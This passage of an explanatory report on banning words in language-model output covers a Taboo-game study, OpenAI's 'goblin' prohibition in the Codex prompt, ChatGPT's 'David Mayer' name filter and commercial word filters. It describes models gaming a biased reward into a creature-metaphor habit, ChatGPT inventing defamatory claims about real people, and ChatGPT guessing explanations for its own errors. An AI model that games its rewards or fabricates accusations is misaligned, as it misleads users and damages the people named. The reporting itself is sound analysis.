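The setting s runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (effectively a complete ban). Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry, "tapestry" is on the list, and s is 0.2. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, so the software still allows "tapestry". This works well for overused words but not for a secret title, because the ban fails when the title is the obvious answer.

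Nobody appears to have published a test of phrase backtracking in a language other than English, and the Italian study checked one word at a time. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) used only prompts, because most commercial models don't give developers access to their internals. Models tend to mix words from related languages into Tulu, a language of southern India, and telling them to avoid those words improved results by 12 to 18 percentage points.

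### How often the models obeyed

The table shows how many of the 194 descriptions contained no forbidden word, no related form and no use of the target.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 66 (34.0%) | 66 (34.0%) | 48 (24.7%) |
| Prompt | 177 (91.2%) | 189 (97.4%) | 140 (72.2%) |
| Stems blocked in advance | 191 (98.5%) | 179 (92.3%) | 160 (82.5%) |
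| Backtracking | 187 (96.4%) | 169 (87.1%) | 159 (82.0%) |
| Steering | 108 (55.7%) | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-OSS with reasoning did worse under constrained decoding than with the prompt, but nearly all of the errors under constrained decoding were uses of the target, which the software didn't block. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS used the target in 34 descriptions under each version of constrained decoding, compared with 25 with no ban and 6 with the prompt. Blocking the related words may leave the target as the most natural word available, while a list of forbidden words in the prompt may suggest that the target is forbidden too. Blocking the target as well would prevent most of these errors.

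If only the listed words and their related forms counted as violations, blocking stems in advance would prevent every violation with all three. This is largely guaranteed by the setup, because the same source supplied both the terms to block and the terms to check for, as with COGNAC's database lists.

The prompt prevented exact matches better than related forms. The number of Gemma's descriptions with an exact forbidden word fell from 101 without the ban to 5 with it, while the number with only a related form fell from 24 to 9. For GPT-OSS without reasoning, the same counts fell from 107 to 31 and from 29 to 17, respectively. Some related forms may be substitutes, since a model that avoids "legno" ("wood") might write "legnoso" ("woody"), although the prompt forbade this too.

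People made the same kind of mistake. Eight volunteers wrote or spoke 159 descriptions. The checker found an exact forbidden word in one and only a related form in 14 others. The volunteers therefore obeyed about 91% of the time, roughly as often as Gemma did with the prompt.

Steering did better than no ban but much worse than the prompt, and its score of 55.7% may be too high. In a sample of 29 steered descriptions, 13 slipped into another language, most often English, French or Spanish. The checker was built for Italian, so it would not flag the English word "wood" when "legno" was banned.

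Other ways of steering may work better, such as the subtraction method of Stolfo and colleagues, which needs only 20 prompts for each banned word. In one example, a model told not to use the word "step" wrote "By following these steps", but with steering it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". The method reduced the use of banned words whether or not the prompt contained the ban. The Taboo study didn't test steering and prompting together.

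Pushing too hard can damage the text. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tried to prevent this with a method that makes a model pay more attention to its instructions. The software accepts the steered model's preferred token only if the unsteered model also finds it plausible:

P(steered choice) ≥ β·P(original choice)

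Both probabilities come from the unsteered model, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. With this method, a model followed every instruction on 78.8% of IFEval prompts, up from 73.5%. The method would probably help less when one answer is obvious. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 and the best alternative has 0.03, a β of 0.1 would make the software reject the alternative and keep "Paris".

### Does reasoning help?

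With the prompt, GPT-OSS obeyed in 189 descriptions when it reasoned first and in 140 when it didn't. Reasoning lets a model draft a description, compare it with the list and replace a word before it answers.

Reasoning may not account for the whole difference, however. The researchers switched it off by starting the model's reply with a marker that sends it straight to its final answer, which may put a model trained to reason at a disadvantage. Without reasoning, Gemma, a smaller model, obeyed far more often than GPT-OSS did.

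The researchers also used a repetition penalty of 1.2 only when GPT-OSS reasoned, to stop it from getting stuck in loops. The penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. In the widely used Hugging Face software, these include tokens in the prompt, which lists the forbidden words. A logit of 10 would fall to 8.3, making the token about five times less likely relative to unpenalized tokens. The penalty may therefore have acted as a weak form of constrained decoding. Running both versions with the same penalty would show whether it did.

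The researchers write that the reasoning model's only remaining violations were inflected or derived forms, but their full results list two descriptions with an exact forbidden word and one with only a related form. The two exact matches may come from two answers that ran out of space before the model finished reasoning, since unfinished reasoning would naturally mention the forbidden words. The researchers suggest that reasoning suppresses the exact words but is less reliable with related ones. Three cases are too few to show such a pattern, though it is plausible, because a model can compare its draft with the list directly but has to work out the related forms itself.

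Other studies found that reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking models to reason step by step lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. In individual answers, models sometimes focused on the content and neglected simple rules, or added helpful extras that broke the rules.

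Their findings on keywords were more favourable. They list "lexical and keyword precision" among the things reasoning improves. Their examples include using the letter q six times and omitting a final full stop, but none involves a forbidden word, and they give no separate score for word bans.

Their scoring may also have exaggerated the harm. One prompt asked for an Italian haiku without commas. The model's haiku had no commas, but the answer was marked as a failure because the model's reasoning contained some. Under the same scoring, a model told not to write "Paris" would fail if its reasoning included a reminder not to write "Paris".

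Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this problem by removing the reasoning before scoring the answers. The study ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered their overall scores by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. It helped with avoiding forbidden words at some model sizes and hurt at others, but it consistently made the models worse at obeying a ban on commas, which are hard to write without.

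The difference between Taboo and IFEval may come from the words they forbid. Many of IFEval's forbidden words are unlikely to appear anyway, so reasoning can't improve compliance much. In Taboo, most descriptions written without a ban would have broken the game's rules. Reasoning may help most when semantic pressure is high, but neither IFEval study compared easy bans with hard ones.

### Could anyone guess the word?

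The Taboo researchers used Gemma and GPT-OSS as guessers too. Each model read a description, and the software checked whether the target's first token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma's descriptions.

| Method | Gemma guessing | GPT-OSS guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Stems blocked in advance | 17.5% | 7.7% |
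| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Both guessers did worst with descriptions written under the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model becomes vague when it tries to avoid forbidden words, while blocking forces it to find a precise paraphrase. Steering may have done well when Gemma guessed simply because 84 of the 194 steered descriptions contained a forbidden word or a related form, and such words make good clues.

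GPT-OSS's own descriptions don't clearly support the researchers' explanation. Without reasoning, constrained decoding made the target easier for Gemma to guess from them than the prompt did, but harder for GPT-OSS. The 34 descriptions that contained the target could account for Gemma's improvement.

The percentages are also low because the models were poor guessers. When the volunteers took time to write their descriptions, other volunteers guessed 85% of the targets. Gemma had the target's first token among its top ten predictions for only 25% of the same kind of description, and GPT-OSS for 2.5%. The measure may account for part of this gap, because a model that knows the word but would begin its answer with "The word is" gets no credit.

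The volunteers guessed the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under constrained decoding, 31.0% of those written under steering and 23.4% of those written under the prompt. These percentages match 24 of 63, 9 of 29 and 15 of 64 descriptions. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between constrained decoding and the prompt about 7% of the time. Some of the descriptions written under constrained decoding may also have contained the target.

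The gap between these models' descriptions and people's descriptions is much larger. The volunteers guessed 31% of the targets from the models' descriptions, compared with 85% from people's written descriptions and 95% from their spontaneous ones. Players could improve a spontaneous description as the others guessed, so the written ones are the fairer comparison.

Many of the models' descriptions were wrong, and the researchers judged 25 of 160 to be unsuitable. With steering, Gemma described "semolino" ("semolina") as a small, hard bump on the skin, and with constrained decoding, as a drop of salty liquid. Both descriptions could pass a check that only looks for forbidden words.

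*Clembench* (2023), an earlier test with Taboo, directly scores how useful a description is. One model describes a word and another has up to three guesses. The pair scores 100 points for a correct first guess, 50 for a second, 33 for a third, and nothing if all three are wrong. A publisher could similarly test descriptions of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* by asking several readers to name the book and counting only the descriptions that omit the title and still lead readers to it.

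## A ban in a shipped product: OpenAI's instruction about goblins

In April 2026, readers found a ban in a prompt that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its tool for writing and editing software. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". This ban is much vaguer than a Taboo card's, which lists the forbidden words.

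OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained the instruction a day later. The company's recent models had developed a habit of using creatures as metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user named pants2 collected examples from the previous model, such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

### Two mentions or four?

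Reports disagree about how often the line appears. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quoted it from two places in the prompt, while *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) counted four in the code. Both counts are right, as a copy of the prompt file in Docs.rs' *lha 1.0.2* shows. The copy comes from another coding tool, whose developers replaced "Codex" with "LHA". The file has two versions of GPT-5.5's prompt, one complete and one with a slot for a personality. Each version contains the line twice, in the rules for final answers and in the rules for progress updates. The model presumably receives one version at a time, with the ban in it twice.

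Other parts of the prompt encourage the style that the ban is meant to restrain. They describe the model as "playful" and capable of "wry humor", and the rule just before the first ban requires final answers to match this personality. OpenAI also used a creature metaphor in the prompt when it told the model not to answer "an older ghost still lingering in the thread".

### How a reward produced the habit

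ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI trained models for it with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward signal for Nerdy also gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors, which nobody had intended.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward gave the answers with creatures higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not report how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for creatures in 16. If each dataset were a coin toss, a result of 16 or more would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.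 Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the style.

A laboratory experiment shows that a judge's bias toward certain words can shape a model in this way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training a model on scores from a judge model that had deliberately been given a bias about wording. On both datasets tested, the biased scores kept rising while scores without the bias fell or levelled off.

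The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to other answers. During training, mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For instance, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 10%, the share of other answers mentioning them might rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. OpenAI also reused its models' answers as examples for later training, which could strengthen the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

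The spread seems to have been less even in actual use. According to the newsletter *chatgpt goblins why openai had to write a restraining order*, a second-hand source, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the Nerdy personality and by 64% under the default one, but fell under the Efficient and Professional ones.

### Counting words in production

OpenAI first noticed the habit after users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed until their use rose more sharply with GPT-5.4.

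The useful step was to break the count down by personality. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Their share of the mentions was therefore 66.7 / 2.5, or about 27 times their share of the replies. The contrast with other replies is larger still:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies. OpenAI points out that the mentions would have been more evenly distributed if the word had simply become popular on the internet.

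These figures are all relative, so they don't show how common goblins were, but they do imply an upper limit if each mention came in a separate reply. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total and contained two thirds of the mentions, so even if every Nerdy reply had mentioned a goblin, only 3.75% of all replies would have done so. pants2 reported seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" in more than half of conversations, which would be far from typical unless conversations were usually long and rarely contained more than one mention.

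Counting words takes little compute and can cover every reply, but OpenAI counted these words because an employee had already noticed them. A program could instead compare how often every word appears before and after a model's release. It would flag many harmless changes, such as the name of a new video game, and someone would have to sort through them.

### Why a match may not be a violation

A string match for "goblin" is enough to detect that the word is becoming more common, but not to enforce OpenAI's instruction, because some uses are legitimate. If a user asks Codex to fix a game in which goblins walk through walls, the answer should mention goblins. OpenAI found the same problem in its own data, where most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

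The phrase "other animals or creatures" makes the ban even harder to check, because programmers often use the names of animals and creatures. Python is a language, pandas is a tool for handling data, and a zombie is a process that has finished but still appears in the system's process list. A checker that searched for every animal and monster would flag a lot of ordinary technical writing, while one that searched for only the six named creatures would miss violations if the model switched to imps or weasels.

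Relevance also depends on the request, so the same sentence can violate the instruction in one conversation and not in another. "There's a gremlin in the login code" is a needless metaphor if the user asked about a failed login, but a fair description if the user's file is called gremlin.py. The checker therefore needs the user's messages and the files the model has read, as well as the reply.

### A check that could cope

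A workable check could combine a word search with an LLM judge:

1. A program searches everything the user sees for the six named creatures, their plurals and a longer list of animals and monsters. It skips blocks of code and fixed technical terms such as "pandas".
2. It marks matches where the same word occurs in the user's request or files. These are probably relevant, but the judge still sees them, because one goblin in a file doesn't justify goblin metaphors throughout the answer.
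3. The judge reads each match with the request and decides whether plain wording could replace the creature without losing anything the user asked for. "Legal goblins" could become "legal problems", so it is a violation. "Goblins walk through walls" could not lose its goblins without obscuring the bug.
4. People check a sample of the judge's decisions, along with some replies in which the search found nothing.

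The search matters because judges make mistakes. The judge chosen by Canaverde and colleagues wrongly rejected 11.5% of answers that followed an instruction. Suppose 70 of 10,000 replies mention a creature, 50 of them for good reason. At that error rate, the judge would raise more than 1,100 false alarms if it checked all 10,000 replies, but about six if it checked only the 70 matches.

A tester also has to run the same tasks without the ban. If 300 of those replies mentioned creatures, 250 of them needlessly, the raw count would fall by 77% with the ban, from 300 to 70, while needless mentions would fall by 92%, from 250 to 20. The raw count understates the effect because it includes the 50 mentions the instruction allows.

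Because of the exception, the model can also fail by leaving out a creature that belongs in the answer. A model that called the goblins in the user's game "the enemy units" would pass any search for forbidden words, but the user might not know which units it meant. The words "absolutely and unambiguously" make this mistake more likely because they extend the ban to doubtful cases. The tester should therefore also count how many of the 50 relevant mentions the model still makes under the ban.

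### Did the instruction work?

OpenAI did not publish a violation rate for the instruction, and it seems no one else did either. Arena, a website where people compare models, charted how often GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and similar words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena added no instruction against gremlins, so its data on GPT-5.5 can serve as a base rate. There is no matching count from Codex with the ban in place.

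*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also has the closest thing to a test. In it, five GPT models answered each of four questions ten times without a system prompt and ten times with the Codex prompt. For three of the questions, the table shows how many of the ten replies mentioned goblins, first without the prompt and then with it.

| Model | Name a creature starting with G | Favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n" | What to discuss about fantasy and adventure |
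|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 → 1 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most: it gave "goblin" as its favourite word in eight replies without the prompt and none with it. GPT-5.4 rose from zero to three in ten on the first question when the prompt was added, but that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI wrote the ban for, never mentioned goblins with or without the prompt, so these three questions can't show whether the ban affected it.

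They also don't test the habit that OpenAI wanted to stop. None of the questions involved coding, and the instruction probably allows "goblin" as an answer to a request for a creature starting with G, because it is relevant there. The Codex prompt is also thousands of words long, and any part of it could have changed the answers. When the fourth question asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" ten times without the prompt and "Good" ten times with it, although the ban doesn't address whether goblins are good or bad.

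OpenAI's investigation found that reward training had caused the habit. The author took the scarcity of goblins in ten runs as evidence against that cause, but ten runs are too few to rule out such a habit. A model that mentioned goblins in 5% of its replies would produce none in ten replies about 60% of the time.

OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex with every line containing "goblins" removed from the prompt. Running the same coding tasks with and without those lines would be an easy and much better experiment, because it would isolate the effect of the ban. The check described above could count the violations.

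### A stopgap and a repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause of the habit. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. When employees saw the habit in Codex, OpenAI added the ban to the prompt as a stopgap.

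A ban in a prompt takes effect at once, requires little work and is easy to withdraw. But it does not change the model, so anyone who uses GPT-5.5 without the Codex prompt, as Arena's visitors did, still sees its habit of mentioning goblins. Fixing the training should lower the semantic pressure towards "goblin", leaving less for an instruction to suppress, but it comes too late for a model already in use.

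Filtering training data by word has the same weakness as checking replies by word. It can remove a useful answer about goblins in a game along with a needless metaphor. OpenAI does not say whether its filter made an exception for relevant uses. A hard filter on the model's replies would have been worse for users, since it would have blocked any mention of the creatures even when users asked about them.

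OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin counts for later models, so the effect of the repair is unknown. Some indirect evidence suggests that the company no longer needed the ban. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex*, a summer 2026 guide to running its models in Codex, includes a later version of the prompt. This version omits the goblin line but keeps the instruction that used to be next to it, a ban on praising a plan by contrasting it with a worse one. The guide doesn't identify the OpenAI model this prompt came from, and DeepSeek may have edited the prompt. The later version also describes a less whimsical personality, which could reduce creature metaphors without any change in training.

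### Prohibitions that pile up

The goblin line was one of several bans on wording in GPT-5.5's prompt. Others covered emojis, em dashes, closing sentences that begin "If you want", and the words "seam", "cut" and "safe-cut" as filler. Such lists tend to grow because adding a ban is easy, while removing one is risky for someone who doesn't know why it is there. After Gizmodo found the goblin line, its reporter considered whether the words might be a trap for detecting attacks on the prompt. Without OpenAI's explanation, an engineer who inherited the prompt would also have had to guess the line's purpose.

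*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this growth in the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. Across 1,867 public code projects, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Wholesale rewrites removed about two thirds of the instructions that disappeared, but the files then grew again. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it individually, which fits the idea that people forget why they added it. The study doesn't count prohibitions separately, but the explanation also applies to them.

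Chakrabarti proposes recording the reason for each instruction in a comment that the next editor sees but the model running the prompt does not. In a simulation built from IFEval's instructions, prompts maintained without comments ended up 211.3% larger than the reference prompt, while those with comments ended up only 1.4% larger. Both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so in that test the comments kept the prompts shorter without improving compliance. For the goblin line, an editor could note in a comment that GPT-5.5 learned the habit from a faulty reward and that the ban should be removed once a model trained without that reward passes the same check.

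## Blocking a name outside the model: ChatGPT and "David Mayer"

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When users asked who David Mayer was, it started to answer, then deleted its text and showed the error message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

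Separate software seems to have enforced the ban on these names by checking the model's text and stopping the reply when it found a match, whereas OpenAI's ban on goblins relied on the model to follow an instruction.

### Signs of a separate filter

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which developers use to run the company's models in their own software. If OpenAI had trained its models to avoid the names, that training should have affected the API too.

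That doesn't rule out a ban in ChatGPT's system prompt, which the API doesn't use. But a model given such a ban leaves the name out or declines in its own words, and it sometimes uses the name anyway. ChatGPT instead stopped with a fixed error message, sometimes in the middle of a word.

Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, described this in an essay reprinted in the center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). When he asked ChatGPT who had founded the center, it named two of his colleagues. When he pressed for more, it started again and broke off, sometimes just before his name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it. This would make sense if a filter ran alongside the model and was not perfectly synchronized with the display. Blocking tokens during generation, as in the Taboo study, would have made the model continue with a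 different word.

ChatGPT could not explain the errors. *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that after OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", the chatbot answered a question about the problem with "I'm not sure what happened there!" *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) quotes another reply that blamed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". A model can't inspect software that checks its text afterwards, so both answers were probably guesses.

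### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". *The New York Times* reported that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection. By 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but the other five names still caused errors.

OpenAI did not say which David Mayer, if any, the block referred to. One candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias, and the historian's family said the confusion had disrupted his travel, bank transactions and post. Another, David Mayer de Rothschild, said he had not asked OpenAI to remove his name.

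In a fuller explanation to Zittrain, OpenAI said that ChatGPT treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making things up about the person. It said the behaviour came from a patch it had made in early 2023 and barely changed since, and that it planned to build something more refined. OpenAI did not publish the patch, so the evidence that it was a separate filter is still mainly how ChatGPT behaved.

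### What reporters inferred

Hood's case is the best documented. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, was among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said he was the one who reported the bribes and had never been charged with a crime, according to Fortune (2023). Ars Technica reports that he threatened to sue and that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

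Turley (2024), a law professor, describes a similar experience in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment complaint against him, set on a trip that never took place, and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He did not sue, and says OpenAI never contacted him.

The table separates the documented background from the reasons OpenAI gave for blocking each name.

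| Name | Documented background | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false claim of bribery | None |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote about a false claim of harassment | None |
| Guido Scorza | Italian regulator who publicised his requests to OpenAI about his personal data | None |
| David Faber | Television news anchor with no known complaint | None |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Made no complaint | A check of several professors' names around 2023 found false statements |
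| David Mayer | Unclear which person, if any | A tool flagged the name by mistake |

Ars Technica inferred that OpenAI had blocked the other names because of complaints about false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew the reasons. The Ars Technica reporter replied in Techdirt's comments that the filter began after the settlement with Hood.

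Hood's complaint may have prompted the patch, though OpenAI has not said so. A Techdirt reader reported errors with his name about a month after his threat, and OpenAI's date of early 2023 also fits. But complaints can't explain the whole list. Zittrain never made one, and Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not blocked when Ars Technica tested his name.

### Is the filter still there?

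In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, repeatedly got the error when it asked ChatGPT who Jonathan Turley was. That spring, the cartoonist Ted Rall, who had accused ChatGPT of libel in a 2023 newspaper article, reported in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that it blocked his name too. Nobody seems to have published a later test, so it is unclear whether the filter still exists in late 2026.

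OpenAI also lets people ask it to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's replies. According to its undated help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, they have to identify the information, link to chats that contain it and explain why it should be removed. OpenAI then weighs their privacy against the public interest, considering whether the information is accurate and whether the person has a public role. These criteria would make it hard to justify hiding every mention of a mayor because one claim about him was false. The page does not mention a name filter or say how OpenAI keeps the information out of replies.

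### What an exact-name filter costs

A filter that matches only a name blocks everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. The filter stops the whole reply, so the teacher loses the other students' names as well. Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor quoted in The Wall Street Journal, says that data protection needs a way to tell people with the same name apart.

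Stopping a reply part-way is also confusing. ChatGPT displays text while the model is still writing, and Zittrain mentions speculation that checking every reply before displaying it would make the chatbot too slow. A filter for an exact name wouldn't need to wait for the whole reply. "Jonathan Zittrain" has 17 characters, so software could hold back the newest 17 characters and catch the name before any of it appeared. The user would no longer see half a name, but the software would still have to stop the reply, remove the name or have the model generate another answer.

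Interrupting a response can reveal that something is blocked. If a quiz chatbot stops after "The author is", the player learns that the next words are forbidden. ChatGPT's errors prompted users to search for more blocked names, and within days newspapers were printing the list.

The filter also blocks true claims as well as false ones. It stops both "Brian Hood reported the bribes" and a sentence accusing him of taking them, because each contains his name. If ChatGPT would mention Hood in 1,000 replies and repeat the false claim in 50 of them, the filter would block those 50 along with 950 harmless replies, including any that corrected the claim. Turley's main objection was that OpenAI had removed all mention of the person instead of only the error.

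Harmless mentions can also come from outside the conversation. Ars Technica expected ChatGPT to be unable to answer questions about the site's article on the blocked names, because the article contains them. It also warned that other people could deliberately use a blocked name to interrupt someone's session.

The filter also misses false claims that don't use the name. If a reply referred to Hood as "the mayor who used to work at Note Printing Australia" and repeated the accusation, his neighbours would know who it meant, but a search for "Brian Hood" would find nothing. Preventing this harm requires checking the claim itself.

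### Word filters that developers can buy

Companies that build their own chatbots can choose what happens when a filter finds a match. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a word filter in Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, developers can list up to 10,000 words and phrases, and one suggested use is blocking competitors' names. The filter looks for exact matches of phrases up to three words long, so a publisher could enter *Nineteen Eighty-Four* but not *The Last Man in Europe*.

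The developer can set the filter to replace a matching reply with a fixed message, or to report the match without changing the reply. Users' messages and the model's replies have separate settings, since a customer may have a good reason to mention a competitor even if the chatbot should not.

Bedrock also has a filter for sensitive information, such as personal data. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes it as a machine-learning system that takes context into account, and developers can add their own search patterns. The filter can block the whole message or mask only the matching text. A separate feature covers forbidden topics.

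Another company, TrueFoundry, sells software that sits between an application and its models, and offers masking in its word filter. Its *Word Filtering* says the filter replaces each match with "[FILTERED]" unless the developer chooses different text. By default, the filter ignores capitalization and matches only whole words.

| Filter | What it matches | What happens to a match |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's name filter in 2024 | Apparently exact names | The reply stops with an error |
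| AWS word filter | Exact words and phrases | A fixed message replaces the reply, or the filter only reports the match |
| AWS sensitive information filter | Personal data judged in context, or custom patterns | Blocks the message or masks the match |
| TrueFoundry word filter | Listed words and phrases, with optional matching of capitals | Masks the match |

Neither word filter's documentation describes approximate matching, which would catch misspelled names. Such matching would also produce more false positives, especially for short names.

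Reporting matches without blocking them lets a developer test a ban by counting matches before customers lose any replies. If the name is banned for privacy reasons, it is also worth checking the logs, because AWS warns that blocked text appears unmasked in Bedrock's logs if logging is on.

### A shop whose competitor is called Next

Next is a British clothing retailer. Suppose a rival shop doesn't want its chatbot to mention Next, so it adds "next" to a word filter that ignores capitals. The table shows what a customer would read if the model wrote a harmless sentence or a forbidden one.

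| Filter setting | "Your coat will arrive next Tuesday." | "Try Next for school shoes." |
|---|---|---|
| Block | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Mask | "Your coat will arrive [FILTERED] Tuesday." | "Try [FILTERED] for school shoes." |
| Report only | No change | No change |

Blocking hides the delivery date. Masking leaves the customer unsure which Tuesday the shop means, and the other sentence still sends the customer to a competitor without naming it. Reporting doesn't enforce the ban.

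Suppose 1,500 out of 10,000 replies use "next" as an ordinary word and another 40 name the retailer. The filter would flag 1,540 replies, and only 2.6% of them would break the ban. If the shop blocked every match, it would lose 1,500 good replies to stop 40 bad ones. Using the same filter on customers' messages would be worse, because it would reject anyone who asked about next-day delivery.

Matching only the capitalised word would reduce false alarms. If 200 of the ordinary uses begin a sentence, as in "Next, enter your order number", and the model always capitalises the retailer's name, the filter would flag 240 replies. One in six would be a real violation, which is still too few to justify blocking them all.

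As in the goblin check, the shop could instead have an LLM judge check those 240 replies before sending them. If the judge had the same 11.5% error rate as Canaverde and colleagues' judge, it would wrongly flag 23 replies and catch nearly all 40 violations. The shop could then ask the model to rewrite the flagged replies, about 63 in total. Most customers would notice no delay, and the customer waiting for a coat would be told that it arrives next Tuesday.
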